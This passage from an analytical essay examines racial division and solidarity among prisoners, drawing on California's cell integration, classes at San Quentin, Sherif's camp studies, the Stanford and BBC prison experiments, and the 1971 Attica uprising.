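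*It'll Never Happen* (Lindsey, 2009) provides some support for this view. Tonya Lindsey, who worked for the corrections department, analysed which men were willing to share a cell with someone of another race. A man's own race wasn't a significant predictor, though prisoners and officers had expected it to be. Gang members were less willing, while older men and those with safety concerns were more willing. The men may have told officials what they thought was safe to say, but if prejudice were the main obstacle, it would have to be about equally common in every racial group.

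News21's *Integrating California's Prison Cells* (2010) reported that by August 2010 the department had introduced the policy in only four of the 30 prisons. More than a dozen prisoners at Folsom, one of the four, said nothing had changed there. On one Mule Creek wing, a board that marked each man's race by colour showed 31 mixed cells out of 100. Thompson's figures for the state's racial makeup imply that random assignment would have produced about 69. The department did not count mixed cells, and a spokeswoman said it would not measure success that way.

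She also said that nobody had reported any racial violence caused by mixed housing. But a lieutenant at Folsom acknowledged that rumours about the plan had raised tensions before a disturbance there in 2009, which prisoners called a riot. The worst violence that year was at Chino, where a fight between Black and Hispanic gang members turned into a riot that injured 175 prisoners. It broke out in a dormitory wing where officials still separated the sleeping places by race. Separation didn't prevent this riot, although one riot can't show that separation causes violence.

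Michael Parks, a Black prisoner at Folsom, told News21 that when he served time in Texas, a man had no say in who his cellmate was, and "you learn to live with him". At Folsom he had lived only with Black prisoners. Having no choice may have protected men in Texas from their own racial groups, because sharing a cell with a man of another race isn't disloyal if nobody can choose a cellmate. In California, a man who refused a cellmate of another race could lose his television and his time on the yard, and spend up to 90 extra days in prison, but News21 found that officials were not forcing men to mix. A man who agreed could therefore look as though he had chosen to break the racial code.

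Marquart also attributed the difference to Texas having more room to separate troublemakers. It had added about 60 prisons in the 1980s and 1990s, while most of California's were far over capacity. Official orders don't always achieve full integration. *Carceral racialization, prison segregation, and the Integrated Housing Program in Arizona* (2024), by Stefano Bloch and Enrique Alan Olivares-Pelayo, describes Arizona prisoners working together to get around it under the state's own integrated housing programme.

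California has kept the policy. In 2024, under the California Code of Regulations' *Integrated Housing*, race still could not be a primary factor in housing. Goodall (2025), in *Non-designated programming facilities provide safe space*, writes that men in almost all minimum and medium security units are now expected to comply with integrated housing. But a rule doesn't show how many cells are mixed, and without that number and a count of assaults, nobody can repeat the Texas comparison there.

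### Classrooms at San Quentin

Classes at Mount Tamalpais College, inside San Quentin prison, give men of different races a reason to cooperate. Students choose their own seats, work on group projects and help each other pass, and teachers encourage them to question the racial code. In *The Classroom and the Yard*, Sadin, Lerman and Fils (2025) asked whether the classes change how the men think and behave.

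The college admits anyone with a high school diploma or its equivalent, in the order they apply. Men near the top of the waiting list should therefore resemble those who have just started, except that they haven't taken any classes. Sadin and colleagues surveyed more than 320 men in 2018 and 2019 and compared those still waiting with new students, who had completed one to four classes, and experienced students, who had completed five or more.

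Experienced students were 18 percentage points more likely than men on the waiting list to report at least five close relationships with people of another race, and 9 points more likely to take part in activities with racially mixed groups. New students were 16 points more likely than men on the waiting list to agree strongly that they liked meeting people of other races, though this difference was only marginally significant until the researchers adjusted for age, race and type of conviction. Answers about trying to associate with people of other races differed in the same direction, but the differences could have been due to chance.

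The waiting list is a good comparison for new students, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in friendships or shared activities. The clearest differences appeared among experienced students, for whom the comparison is weaker because they had chosen to stay in mixed classes and had had more time at San Quentin to make friends. The survey compared different men at different stages, so it can't show that any one of them changed. All the men surveyed had applied to a college, which many prisoners never do, and only about a third of those eligible answered the first survey.

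Evidence that the change reached the yard comes mainly from interviews with 27 former students. One, whom Sadin and colleagues call Clayton, said school and the yard were "like night and day", because white and Black prisoners didn't associate on the yard. But he also said that men who kept meeting in classes could develop a relationship that continued on the yard. Another thought the curriculum had affected how people treated each other in the rest of the prison. The researchers didn't observe the yard or survey men outside the college. Their question about mixed activities also didn't distinguish between activities in class and elsewhere.

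Only about 7 percent of San Quentin's prisoners were taking classes at any one time, so most of the men around a student on the yard were not students. Like the former prisoners Trammell interviewed, he might have friends of other races and still follow the racial code.

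## Experiments with staged prisons and rival groups

Texas was making many other changes while it mixed its cells, and the students at San Quentin had chosen to take mixed classes. Psychologists can avoid some of these complications by setting up a camp or a mock prison, assigning people to groups, and changing the conditions themselves. But they can't ethically make the place as harsh as a real prison or keep people in it for long. Fewer than a hundred boys and men took part in the four experiments most relevant to prisoners' unity.

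### Sherif's summer camps

Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, thought groups became enemies when they competed for something only one of them could have. In the summer of 1954 he tested this at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma on 22 boys aged about eleven, who believed they were at an ordinary camp. All were white, Protestant and from stable homes, and none had met before. Sherif split them into two matched groups and kept them apart for about a week, while each group chose a name (the Rattlers and the Eagles) and developed its own leaders and habits.

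The staff, posing as camp counsellors, then announced a tournament with medals and pocketknives for the winners and nothing for the losers. The boys traded insults, burned a flag and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films didn't help, and the boys threw food at each other. They became friendlier only after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. Both groups searched for a fault in the camp's water supply, and they used their tug-of-war rope to pull a truck that wouldn't start. Sherif reported that the share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles rose from about 6 percent before these tasks to 36 percent afterwards. The share of the Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers rose from about 8 to 23 percent.

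The camp experiment supports the view that people from rival groups need a joint task as well as contact to get along. Prisoners had such a task in San Quentin's classrooms but not in a shared cell in Texas. But as far as the boys knew, nobody at the camp was to blame for the problem with the water supply. Prisoners who share a problem can usually blame someone for it, and they may blame another race instead of the staff.

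Sherif had tried a similar study a year earlier, near Middle Grove in upstate New York, and abandoned it. The psychologist Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys* (2018) reconstructs what happened. Sherif let the boys spend their first days together and make friends before he divided them into Panthers and Pythons. After the Pythons lost a tug-of-war, they said the Panthers had deserved to win. Staff secretly took clothes and cut down the Panthers' flag, hoping the Panthers would blame the Pythons, but the Pythons swore on a Bible that they hadn't done it and the quarrel died down. Finally a member of staff wrecked the Panthers' tent and broke a boy's ukulele. The two groups put the tent back up together and began to suspect the counsellors. One boy told the counsellors that maybe they had just wanted to see how the boys would react.

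Friendships made in the first few days may not be what protected the 1953 boys, because Sherif had also split up new friends at a camp in 1949, and those boys did become hostile. So although Sherif kept the groups apart from the start at Robbers Cave in 1954, and California's reception centres likewise separated men by race before they could get to know each other, that separation may not explain the hostility. Unlike the other boys, those in 1953 worked out that the adults were provoking them. Robert Weide's claim that California's guards set prisoners against each other raises the question of whether prisoners could also tell who had started a quarrel. In 1953 the Panthers could ask the Pythons and believe the answer, which would be harder for a prisoner whose racial code limits whom he may talk to.

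Perry also argues that the staff at Robbers Cave encouraged the hostility they were supposed to observe. The two camps therefore can't establish that competition alone makes groups hostile. Both also involved children on a summer holiday.

### How the Stanford guards divided their prisoners

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a mock prison. Stanford News reports that his team picked the two dozen applicants who seemed the most normal and healthy, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. On the second day the prisoners revolted together, barricading themselves in their cells, tearing the numbers off their uniforms and insulting the guards. Zimbardo ended the Stanford Prison Experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks, and it became famous for the guards' cruelty.

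The guards called in reinforcements, drove the prisoners back from the doors with a fire extinguisher, stripped them and took away their beds. They put the ringleaders in solitary confinement. But force was hard to sustain, since the nine guards worked in shifts and couldn't all be there all the time. According to HowStuffWorks' *How the Stanford Prison Experiment Worked*, the guards then set up a "privilege" cell, with beds and good meals for the three best-behaved prisoners. After half a day they moved some men between the good and bad cells, as Damn Interesting recounts. Zimbardo says the rebels suspected that the men who had been in the good cell were now informers, and the prisoners stopped trusting each other. Former convicts advising him said real guards used similar methods to break up alliances, and used race to set Black, white and Hispanic prisoners against each other.

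Later in the week a replacement prisoner, number 416, refused to eat to force his release. *A Kafkaesque Element*, a page on the Stanford Prison Experiment's own website, describes the other prisoners by then as "just a bunch of isolated individuals hanging on". The guards locked 416 in solitary confinement and told the others they could get him out by giving up their blankets, but most kept them. These men had rebelled together a few days earlier and were still under the same guards, so shared mistreatment was evidently not enough to keep them united.

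Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who later ran their own prison study, think the revolt collapsed because Zimbardo led the prisoners to believe that they couldn't leave, not because of the privileged cell. This explanation fits poorly with social identity theory, which Reicher and Haslam favour, because people who can't leave a low-status group are supposed to be more likely to act together. They could reply that prisoners who thought they couldn't leave also stopped imagining that anything could change. Since the guards used force, isolation and privileges within a short time, we can't tell which of these did most to end the revolt.

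Critics have attacked the way Zimbardo ran and reported the experiment. Before it began, he told the guards that they could create "a sense of fear to some degree" and leave prisoners powerless. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) adds that he gave them riot batons borrowed from the police, and that his assistant reprimanded several guards for not being dominant enough. But Zimbardo told Stanford News that staff often had to remind the guards not to humiliate prisoners. Both accounts may be true of different guards at different moments, and in both the experimenters were shaping what the guards did. Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, used the project's archives and interviews with 15 participants. He found that the guards had received precise instructions and didn't know that they were subjects too, that the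 researchers had collected data incompletely, and that participants were almost never fully absorbed in the situation.

These findings seriously weaken Zimbardo's claim that ordinary men become cruel simply because they are given power. They weaken the narrower claim that guards can divide prisoners with selective rewards less, because the privileges could have that effect whoever thought of them. But hardly anyone recorded what the prisoners thought of each other. The account of how they lost trust in each other comes mostly from Zimbardo, and Retraction Watch suggests that even their rebelliousness may have come partly from films about prison. All but one of the participants were white, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when guards divide men by race.

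### The BBC Prison Study

Reicher and Haslam ran a study in December 2001 in a mock prison in a north London film studio, while the BBC filmed it for television. They wanted to find out when people act as members of the group they have been put in, and when a weaker group resists a stronger one. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* reports that psychological tests, interviews and police checks reduced 332 applicants to 27 men, from whom they selected 15 of different ages, classes and ethnic backgrounds. They sorted the 15 into five sets of three men with similar scores for racism, authoritarianism and liking for hierarchy. One man picked at random from each set became a guard, and the other two became prisoners.

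The experiment started with five guards and nine prisoners, who were held three to a cell. The researchers kept a tenth prisoner back until later. The guards had keys, a punishment cell, much better food than the prisoners, and snacks and cigarettes that they could give or withhold. The researchers banned violence and listed some basic rights for prisoners, but otherwise let the guards decide how to run the prison.

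At first a prisoner could hope to become a guard, because the researchers had announced that their selection tests were imperfect and that the guards could promote a prisoner on Day 3 if he showed the right qualities. The prisoners resented their food and cells from the start, but many tried to earn the promotion and they had no common plan. In Cell 2, two of the three men worked hard to be promoted. One said he wanted to be a guard "because they get all the luxuries".

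On Day 3 the guards promoted a man from outside Cell 2, and the researchers announced that nobody else would be promoted. Almost at once the men in Cell 2 began planning together to challenge the guards. When one of them hesitated, a cellmate reminded him that they were hungry while the guards slept under duvets. He said he thought the guards did care about them, but he promised to back the others fully.

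Every morning the men rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they identified with the prisoners and with the guards. Reicher and Haslam subtracted each man's score for the other group from his score for his own. Among the eight prisoners they analysed, this difference rose steadily over six days and was particularly high on Day 4, the morning after the promotion. The prisoners also became less willing to obey and less depressed. The guards identified with each other less over time, although with only five guards the decline could easily have been chance.

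The prisoners' scores were already rising before the promotion, on Day 2, when the guards began to enforce the rules. The study also had no second prison where promotion stayed possible, so the men might have grown closer anyway after several days together. The strongest evidence that closing off promotion mattered comes from Cell 2, where a man who had been trying to join the guards began plotting against them as soon as he no longer could. Reicher and Haslam also cite earlier laboratory experiments in which people identified more with a low-status group once they could not leave it.

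### How the guards lost control

On Day 4 a prisoner threw his lunch plate on the floor and demanded better food. His two cellmates joined in, as the three had planned, asking for cigarettes and treatment for a blister. Some guards wanted to punish them and others wanted to make concessions. One guard gave in to the demand for a cigarette so the men would return to their cell. The prisoners danced with joy in their cell, while the guards argued about what had gone wrong.

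Reicher and Haslam had planned to announce a few days later that the guards and prisoners did not really differ in ability, so that the guards' privileges would seem unfair. They dropped the announcement because the prisoners were already in revolt, so the study didn't separately test whether prisoners need to think a regime illegitimate before they resist it.

The tenth prisoner, an experienced trade union official, arrived on Day 5. He told a guard that guards and prisoners were both suffering from the heat and should complain together to the researchers. The guard agreed. The official also set up a forum where the two sides could negotiate on more equal terms. Guards and prisoners briefly looked as if they might unite against the researchers, as the Panthers and Pythons had. After the researchers withdrew the official on Day 6, confidence fell in both groups. That night the men in Cell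 2 broke out and occupied the guards' quarters, and everyone accepted that the guards' regime was finished.

Only three men carried out this last act of the revolt. The questionnaires show that the other prisoners also felt closer to the group, but not how many of them would have taken a risk for it.

Reicher and Haslam had expected the guards to identify with their superior position from the beginning, but several were afraid of being authoritarian or of looking authoritarian to a television audience. The prisoners became bolder as they watched the guards quarrel, so breakdown theory could explain the outcome almost as well as social identity theory. A prison with confident, united guards might close off promotion without provoking a revolt.

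### The commune that followed

All but two of the participants wanted to carry on, and they agreed to live as a self-governing commune. It worked very well at first. Men who had been enemies became friends, and they did their chores better than before. But the leaders of the revolt felt they no longer had an important role. They stopped doing their share, then broke the commune's rules, and within a day they were plotting to destroy it. The commune's supporters had never agreed on what to do about people who wouldn't cooperate.

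On the commune's second morning the breakfast was poor by chance, and its supporters wrongly took this as a sign that the researchers disapproved of them. One former guard and three former prisoners then proposed a new and harsher regime with themselves as guards. The others mostly listened in silence. Some later admitted they had become less opposed to someone else taking responsibility for order, and their scores for authoritarianism had risen since the study began. The researchers could not allow anyone to impose such a regime by force, so they ended the study on Day 8.

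David Skarbek's governance theory plausibly explains the commune's troubles. Prisoners who have driven out their guards still need someone to assign work and deal with rule-breakers. If they can't do this together, some of them may accept rule by a few tough men, as many prisoners do under gangs. However, the commune is weak evidence for how prisoners would govern themselves after a real revolt, because it lasted about two days, there were no drugs or debts, and violence was forbidden.

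### What cameras and volunteers change

Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, questioned whether research driven by a television company's interests could be scientifically legitimate. Times Higher Education's *The changing of the guard* quotes him calling the study "scientifically irresponsible" and "made for TV". Reicher and Haslam reply that they designed and ran the research themselves, and that the men could hardly have faked their behaviour and their questionnaire answers for more than a week. They add that the cameras were present throughout, so filming alone can't explain why prisoners who obeyed on Day 2 rebelled on Day 4.

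This is a good reply to the charge of play-acting, but the cameras did affect the result. Reicher and Haslam think some guards held back because of who might be watching. Officers in a prison with no outside audience might have punished the men in Cell 2 and stopped the revolt on Day 4.

The greater difference from real life was that the prisoners had little to lose. They were volunteers and knew they would be home within days. A real prisoner who joins a revolt may spend extra years inside, and if he has defied his own racial group, other men may stab him. The BBC's participants were of different ethnic backgrounds, but the researchers had chosen them partly because they scored low on a test of racism, and they had no history of violence between their groups. The study suggests that losing the chance to advance individually can draw prisoners together when race isn't already dividing them,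 but it didn't test whether the same loss would overcome an existing racial division.

### Resistance in real prisons

*When Prisoners Take Over the Prison* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) compares the two prison experiments with rebellions by prisoners in Northern Ireland, South Africa and Nazi Germany. The rebels could not go home when they chose, and many risked their lives. Haslam and Reicher present these rebellions as further evidence that a shared identity helps prisoners resist.

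The cases are all rebellions, so they can't show how often prisoners in a similar position fail to rebel. In the Nazi camps, most prisoners had no chance of improving their position and every reason to think their treatment unjust, yet revolts were rare. The revolt at the Sobibor death camp in October 1943 came soon after a group of Soviet Jewish prisoners of war arrived. Their military experience helped the camp's underground organise an escape. Like the trade union official in the BBC study, they brought skills they had learned outside. A sense of unity may not help prisoners much if none of them can plan or lead.

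In Northern Ireland, republican prisoners refused to wear prison uniforms after officials withdrew their special status in 1976, and ten of them died on hunger strike in 1981. They showed great solidarity, but they identified as republicans, which did nothing to unite them with loyalist prisoners. A strong shared identity can therefore help prisoners resist the authorities and still leave the prison divided.

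Unequal treatment by race doesn't always turn prisoners against each other. In *Long Walk to Freedom* (1994), Nelson Mandela recalled that officials on Robben Island, in South Africa, gave African prisoners short trousers and poorer food than Indian prisoners or those the government classed as Coloured, meaning of mixed ancestry. The political prisoners demanded the same food and clothing for everyone, and the authorities eventually gave them all the same diet. The African National Congress and its rival, the Pan Africanist Congress, still kept their own members and leaders.

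Many of these prisoners had already worked across racial lines against apartheid, and they blamed the government, not the men who got more, for the unequal rations. The government also kept white political prisoners off the island. California's reception centres sorted men by race too, but most new arrivals had no political organisation to tell them whom to blame, and the group that met them on the yard was usually of their own race.

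## Attica, September 1971

On 9 September 1971, prisoners seized most of Attica, a maximum security prison in rural western New York, and held part of it for four days. Senior judges appointed nine citizens, one a former prisoner, to find out what had happened and why. The New York State Special Commission on Attica (1972), usually called the McKay Commission after its chairman, interviewed about 1,600 of Attica's 2,243 prisoners and about 400 of its 450 officers. Prosecutors were preparing criminal charges at the same time, so prisoners had good reason to play down what they had done. Most of the 80 or so men whom officials suspected of leading the revolt, or of committing crimes during it, refused to talk, so the Commission heard less from leaders than from men who had followed or kept out of the way.

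*Blood in the Water* (2016), by the historian Heather Ann Thompson, and *Tip of the Spear* (2023), by the anthropologist Orisanmi Burton, draw on records and testimony that the Commission lacked. Both authors condemn how the state ended the revolt, but they disagree about what the prisoners were fighting for.

### Unequal confinement

In September 1971, 54 percent of Attica's prisoners were Black, 37 percent white and 9 percent Puerto Rican. *Caged Revolutionaries* (Shahan, 2012), an undergraduate thesis on unity among the rebels, reports that the officers were white, except perhaps for one Puerto Rican man whom the administration could never produce for the investigators.

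Officials no longer segregated prisoners as openly as they had in the early 1960s, but white men still tended to get the better jobs. In the metal shop, which prisoners considered the worst assignment, more than 76 percent of the workers were Black or Spanish-speaking, compared with about 63 percent of the whole prison. The workers earned 6 to 29 cents a day in 1970 and called the place the "slave shop". Many Puerto Rican prisoners knew only Spanish and were still asking for permission to write to their families in Spanish. Men often sat with their own race at meals. When an interviewer raised this with one officer, the officer asked how the interviewer would like to eat sitting "between two coloreds".

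Prisoners at Attica did not all endure the same hardship, and white prisoners had a better chance than Black prisoners of improving their position. In these respects, Attica was more like California's prisons than its later reputation suggests.

Attica's organised groups recruited men through religion or politics. They included the Nation of Islam (the "Black Muslims"), its more militant offshoot the Five Percenters, the Black Panthers, and the Young Lords, a Puerto Rican organisation. Nothing in the Commission's account suggests that these groups tried to enrol every prisoner of one race or took responsibility for their members' debts. White activists were only starting to organise, so no white group was strong enough to order white prisoners to stay out of a joint protest.

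The groups quarrelled, mostly over belief and tactics. The Panthers talked of violence, which put off the Muslims. The Muslims complained that the kitchen served too much pork, but got little support from the Young Lords, since pork is a staple of Puerto Rican cooking. The Five Percenters thought peaceful requests were a waste of time.

### How the groups drew together

In July 1970 about 450 men sat down in the metal shop and refused to work, after officials had locked up and transferred prisoners who asked for higher wages. The strikers harmed nobody and elected two representatives, and the state's corrections commissioner agreed to pay between 25 cents and a dollar a day. Within a week, officials had transferred several organisers. The men had learned that they could win concessions by acting together, but that officials would punish their leaders for it.

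That November, prisoners at Auburn, another New York prison, held officers hostage for a day in a dispute over celebrating Black Solidarity Day. They released the officers after a promise of no reprisals. Officials then sent several men they regarded as leaders to segregation cells at Attica, and a federal judge ordered Attica to let them join the other prisoners. The transfers, meant to break up the protest at Auburn, had brought experienced organisers to Attica, and their story of the broken promise spread quickly.

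In 1971 a prisoner led a sociology class at Attica that included men of all races from every cellblock. They discussed prisoners' rights and how people outside had protested, and fell silent if an officer walked in. In the exercise yards, self-taught lawyers held classes on criminal law, and younger men argued about politics. Officials had banned *Soledad Brother*, the prison letters of the Black revolutionary George Jackson, but prisoners passed round handwritten copies.

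On 2 July five men who called themselves the Attica Liberation Faction sent a manifesto, modelled on one from California's Folsom prison, to the new commissioner, Russell Oswald. They asked for lawyers at parole hearings, better food, medical care and working conditions, and an end to isolating men for their political beliefs. Prisoners of any race would have benefited from these changes. The five claimed to speak for "all races and social segments" and later wrote that committees in each block had won majority support for their petitions. The Commission found that the faction never had more than five members, but thought most prisoners shared its grievances.

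Attica's superintendent, Vincent Mancusi, wanted to transfer the five men. Oswald refused, but promised only to study their demands. In August the prisoners complained that officers were searching cells and confiscating petitions. Staff were also cutting articles about prisons out of newspapers the prisoners had paid for.

Informers told officers that the Panthers were trying to unite the organisations and that one Muslim leader was resisting. When officers heard that other prisoners meant to kill him for this, officials moved him to another prison. In mid-August, soon after he left, officers saw a row of Muslims and a row of Panthers facing each other across a yard, with the leaders of both groups at a table between them. Several Young Lords seemed to be acting as intermediaries. By protecting the Muslim leader, officials had probably made it easier to form the alliance they feared. The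 groups were forming a coalition of factions, and the officers mentioned no white group when they described the meeting.

On 21 August guards at San Quentin shot and killed George Jackson. The next morning many men at Attica came out of their cells in silence and lined up in pairs, with a Black man at the head of each row. Some wore black armbands. They went to breakfast and didn't eat. Not everyone joined in, and many who did weren't sure what the fast was for, but by noon everybody knew. About 700 men sat silently in one mess hall, which terrified the young officers on duty.

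The fast is in some ways better evidence than the September uprising that prisoners united willingly, because no prisoners were yet guarding the exits. Still, a man who ate would have stood out. The Commission also gives no count of participants by race, so the fast may have been mainly a Black protest that some white prisoners joined.

### An unplanned start

On 8 September an officer saw a Black prisoner, Leroy Dewer, apparently fighting in a yard. Most accounts that Shahan compares agree that he was practising football moves with Ray Lamorie, an older white man. Tom Wicker, a *New York Times* columnist who later came to Attica as an observer, wrote that Lamorie got involved only afterwards, to defend Dewer. When a lieutenant intervened, Dewer hit him, other prisoners gathered round, and the officers retreated. That evening officers took both men to segregation cells. On either account,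 they punished a white prisoner who had taken a Black prisoner's side. Bert Useem and Peter Kimball, the sociologists who explained riots by administrative breakdown, suggest that the officers' retreat made the prisoners feel more powerful.

The next morning men from the same cellblock attacked another lieutenant in a locked tunnel. They threw themselves at a gate leading to "Times Square", the junction of the tunnels from the four main cellblocks, and it broke at a faulty weld nobody had known about. They fractured the skull of William Quinn, the officer on duty there, and took the keys. By half past ten, 1,281 prisoners were in D Yard with more than 40 hostages.

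Oswald always believed that revolutionaries had planned the revolt, and two officers said staff had intercepted notes about it weeks earlier. The Commission makes a stronger case that nobody planned it. Planners would have been unlikely to start in a locked tunnel just after leaving a mess hall full of other prisoners. Nothing happened elsewhere until the rebels arrived. They burned the prison shop before emptying it of food and never seriously tried to capture the powerhouse. Most of the later leaders took no part in the first violence. Richard Clark, a Muslim minister and one of these leaders, said informers would have given away any plan, though he had reason to deny there was one.

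Prisoners did not all act together during those hours. When the alarm reached the school, an officer offered to lead the 55 men there to safety, and almost all of them went with him. An older Black prisoner escorted another officer safely through the crowd, and other prisoners called him a "pig saver" and broke four of his ribs.

### Governing the yard

At first D Yard had no leaders. White prisoners stood together, afraid that a race riot had begun, while other men shared out looted cigarettes and sweets or swallowed pills from the medicine chests. Roger Champen, a Black prisoner, had taught law classes for years, and many white men also respected him. When he saw quarrels starting over the cigarettes, he took an officer's megaphone, climbed on a table and told the men to pull themselves together. Another speaker said this was not a race riot and that there were no white, Black or Puerto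 Rican inmates, "only inmates".

The speakers banned drugs, fighting, sex and any harm to the hostages, and some men remembered hearing that the penalty was death. Nobody could leave the yard without a pass, and the organisers used the prison's own forms as passes. The men elected representatives the next day, according to The Marshall Project (2021), whose day-by-day account draws partly on Thompson's book. Shahan writes that each cellblock chose its own leaders.

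The leaders of the Panthers, Muslims, Young Lords and Five Percenters had agreed to put aside their differences for the time being, in what the Commission calls an "uneasy alliance". They told their followers that all prisoners were one people, but they still led separate factions and went on competing for attention, especially in front of television cameras.

They also formed a security force, in which as many as 300 men served at one time or another. The first volunteers were almost all Black. The organisers clearly wanted a racially mixed force, so they asked Sam Melville and other white prisoners to recruit whites, and made a similar effort among Spanish speakers. Melville was a revolutionary serving a sentence for bombing public buildings. Some of the men the recruiters approached were surprised that anyone wanted them and joined readily, others joined out of fear, and several refused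 without suffering for it.

The Muslims formed a ring around the hostages, gave them blankets and fought off men who wanted to kill them. The New York State Museum's *Open Wounds*, an exhibition on the revolt, praises the "extraordinary lengths" to which they went. But Clark, in a memoir that Shahan quotes, wrote that Muslims considered all white men devils and protected the hostages only to have something to bargain with. Evidently he could help run a joint protest with white prisoners without thinking any better of white people.

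On Sunday, about 20 Black prisoners in robes taken from the chapel came to seize the hostages. One carried a homemade machete with "executioner" painted on the blade. The Black Muslim prisoners guarding the hostages lined up shoulder to shoulder, ready to fight. A fight between these two groups of Black prisoners was the worst danger to the coalition at that moment, but the men in robes backed away.

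### Demands and negotiations

On Thursday afternoon about a dozen men wrote the first list of demands, which included complete amnesty, transport to a "Non-Imperialistic country" and federal control of the prison. Only the 40 or 50 men standing nearby heard it, and they shouted their approval. A second list, of 15 "Practical Proposals", included the minimum wage, religious freedom, better food and medical care, and an end to censorship. These were reforms that white prisoners could support, even if some mattered more to Black and Puerto Rican men.

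Officials traditionally refused to negotiate with prisoners who held hostages, but Oswald went into the yard to negotiate. At the prisoners' request, he admitted 33 outside observers, including Wicker and the radical lawyer William Kunstler. By Saturday the observers had worked out 28 reforms that Oswald would accept. He would also waive charges for property damage, but not for crimes such as assault or homicide.

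Quinn died of his injuries the same day. Many men feared that prosecutors would charge them with his murder even if they had not been near him, and that night the prisoners rejected the offer. A majority later told the Commission that they would have accepted it but had been afraid to contradict the speakers. By then they knew the consequences of the refusal and might face charges themselves, so some probably exaggerated how willing they had been to settle. But the voting was informal, and the loudest men could determine the outcome.

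Governor Nelson Rockefeller refused to come to Attica, although the observers begged him to. Early on Monday, 13 September, Oswald sent a final message asking the men to release the hostages. They refused, took eight blindfolded hostages to a walkway in view of the police, and held knives to the hostages' throats.

A helicopter dropped tear gas. State police and corrections officers fired more than 2,000 bullets and pellets into the prison in six minutes, according to the New York State Museum. None of the prisoners had a gun. The gunfire killed 29 prisoners and ten hostages. The museum counts nine hostages, but the memorial it describes to 11 staff members fits ten hostages and Quinn. In all, 43 people died, including Quinn and three prisoners killed by other prisoners before the assault.

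Officials told reporters that prisoners had cut the hostages' throats. The next day a medical examiner found that every dead hostage had died of gunshot wounds. Guards stripped and beat the prisoners who had surrendered. The state later charged 62 prisoners but only one member of the forces that had retaken the prison. In 2000 it agreed to pay the prisoners and their families $12 million.

### How many white prisoners took part

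The Commission's figures for the racial composition of D Yard make it possible to estimate how much of each group was there.

| Group | Share of all prisoners | Share of D Yard | Part of the group that was in D Yard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 54.2% | 63.8% | About 67% |
| Puerto Rican | 8.7% | 9.5% | About 62% |
| White and other | 37.1% | 26.7% | About 41% |

By this estimate, about 340 of the men in the yard were white or from other small groups, too many to call the revolt exclusively Black or Puerto Rican. But white prisoners were much less likely than the others to be in the yard.

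The figures don't measure support for the revolt, since a man might have been in D Yard only because rebels had found him in his cell and marched him there. The rebels also broke into the metal shops, where most workers were Black or Spanish-speaking, so some of the racial imbalance in the yard may reflect how officials had assigned work.

White prisoners' roles in the revolt also differed. Melville was a committed revolutionary who recruited guards. Thompson's history describes Jerry Rosenberg, a white self-taught lawyer, as one of the prisoners' spokesmen. But many white men did as little as they could. One 26-year-old testified that he stayed in a tent playing cards with 22 other men, Black, white and Puerto Rican, and paid little attention to the negotiations. He was still living peacefully in close quarters with men of other races during a crisis that might easily have set them against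 each other.

Men of all races were reluctant to take part. Frank Wald, a captain held hostage, guessed that about 200 prisoners were running things and a thousand were there against their will. He was blindfolded for much of the time, so his numbers are unreliable, but many prisoners also said they would have left if they could. The prisoners' security guards watched the exits day and night. One prisoner who helped carry a wounded hostage to the authorities' lines went back to the yard. He said the officers were standing there with rifles and nobody had offered him the chance to stay. Men could therefore remain in D Yard because they supported the revolt, or because they feared the security force or the officers outside.

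White men in D Yard followed leaders of other races for four days, but this is weak evidence of a common prisoner identity because many of them had no safe alternative. The white men who volunteered for the security force are better evidence, as are those who refused to join it but stayed on good terms with the men who did.

### The three prisoners whom other prisoners killed

The leaders kept some men they distrusted under "house arrest" in D Block and forced others to dig a ditch. When the police retook the prison, they found three of the men under house arrest dead: Kenneth Hess, Barry Schwartz and Michael Privitera. Other prisoners had stabbed and beaten them to death. The Marshall Project reports that all three were white and that the killers are believed to have considered them traitors to the uprising or a threat to the hostages.

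Schwartz had been a clerk in A Block. On the first morning he found three officers hiding in a cell, mopped up the blood outside it and told them to keep quiet so the rebels might forget they were there. He also looked after the wallet of a lieutenant, who eventually got it back but never saw Schwartz again.

All three men killed were white, which would have happened only about once in fifty times if the killers had picked men at random from the yard. Three deaths are too few to prove much, and these men did not come under suspicion independently of one another. A Black prisoner who helped an officer also suffered for it, though he survived. But the guards were white, and rebels may have found it easier to believe that a white prisoner would betray them. White prisoners could therefore be at greater risk if anyone doubted their loyalty, even if leaders ordered every race to act together.

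We also don't know how much control the spokesmen had over the killers. A small force of prisoners, many of them Five Percenters, occupied B and D blocks and followed its own leaders. Several men told the Commission that this force held the real power. We can't dismiss the murders as the work of men outside the revolt, but they don't prove that the elected representatives ordered them.

### What Tom Wicker could see

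In *A Time to Die* (1975), his memoir of the revolt, Wicker admired how Black and white prisoners treated each other. He was a Southerner who had thought a great deal about race, and the cooperation he saw was real. But the prisoners had asked for him by name, and their own security guards escorted the observers through the yard. He saw mostly what happened around the negotiating tables, where the guards had herded many of the men who would rather have stayed away. From there he could not know who was being held in D Block, or what a silent man in the crowd would have said in private.

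Warren Hanson, a local surgeon, saw more of the ordinary prisoners because he spent several hours in the yard on each of three days, treating the sick and injured. On Saturday night he told officials that perhaps 12 to 25 men were running an "absolute tyranny", in which the security guards were the officers and everyone else had no say. His judgement may have been affected by having just waited over an hour while the leaders argued about whether to release him.

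Wicker and Hanson do not really contradict each other. Hanson complained about a few men's power over the rest, not about hostility between the races. Prisoners could get on well across racial lines and still be afraid to disagree with their leaders. The men's later comments about the 28 reforms suggest that the lack of racial conflict did not mean general agreement.

### A protest for human rights or a Black revolution

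Thompson presents Attica mainly as a struggle by men who demanded that the state treat them as human beings, and the New York State Museum takes a similar view. The July manifesto and the practical proposals support this interpretation. Herman Badillo, a congressman and one of the observers, called the 28 reforms a desperate attempt "to achieve a decent standard of survival". On this reading, white prisoners could join because anyone can want better food, medical care and fair parole hearings.

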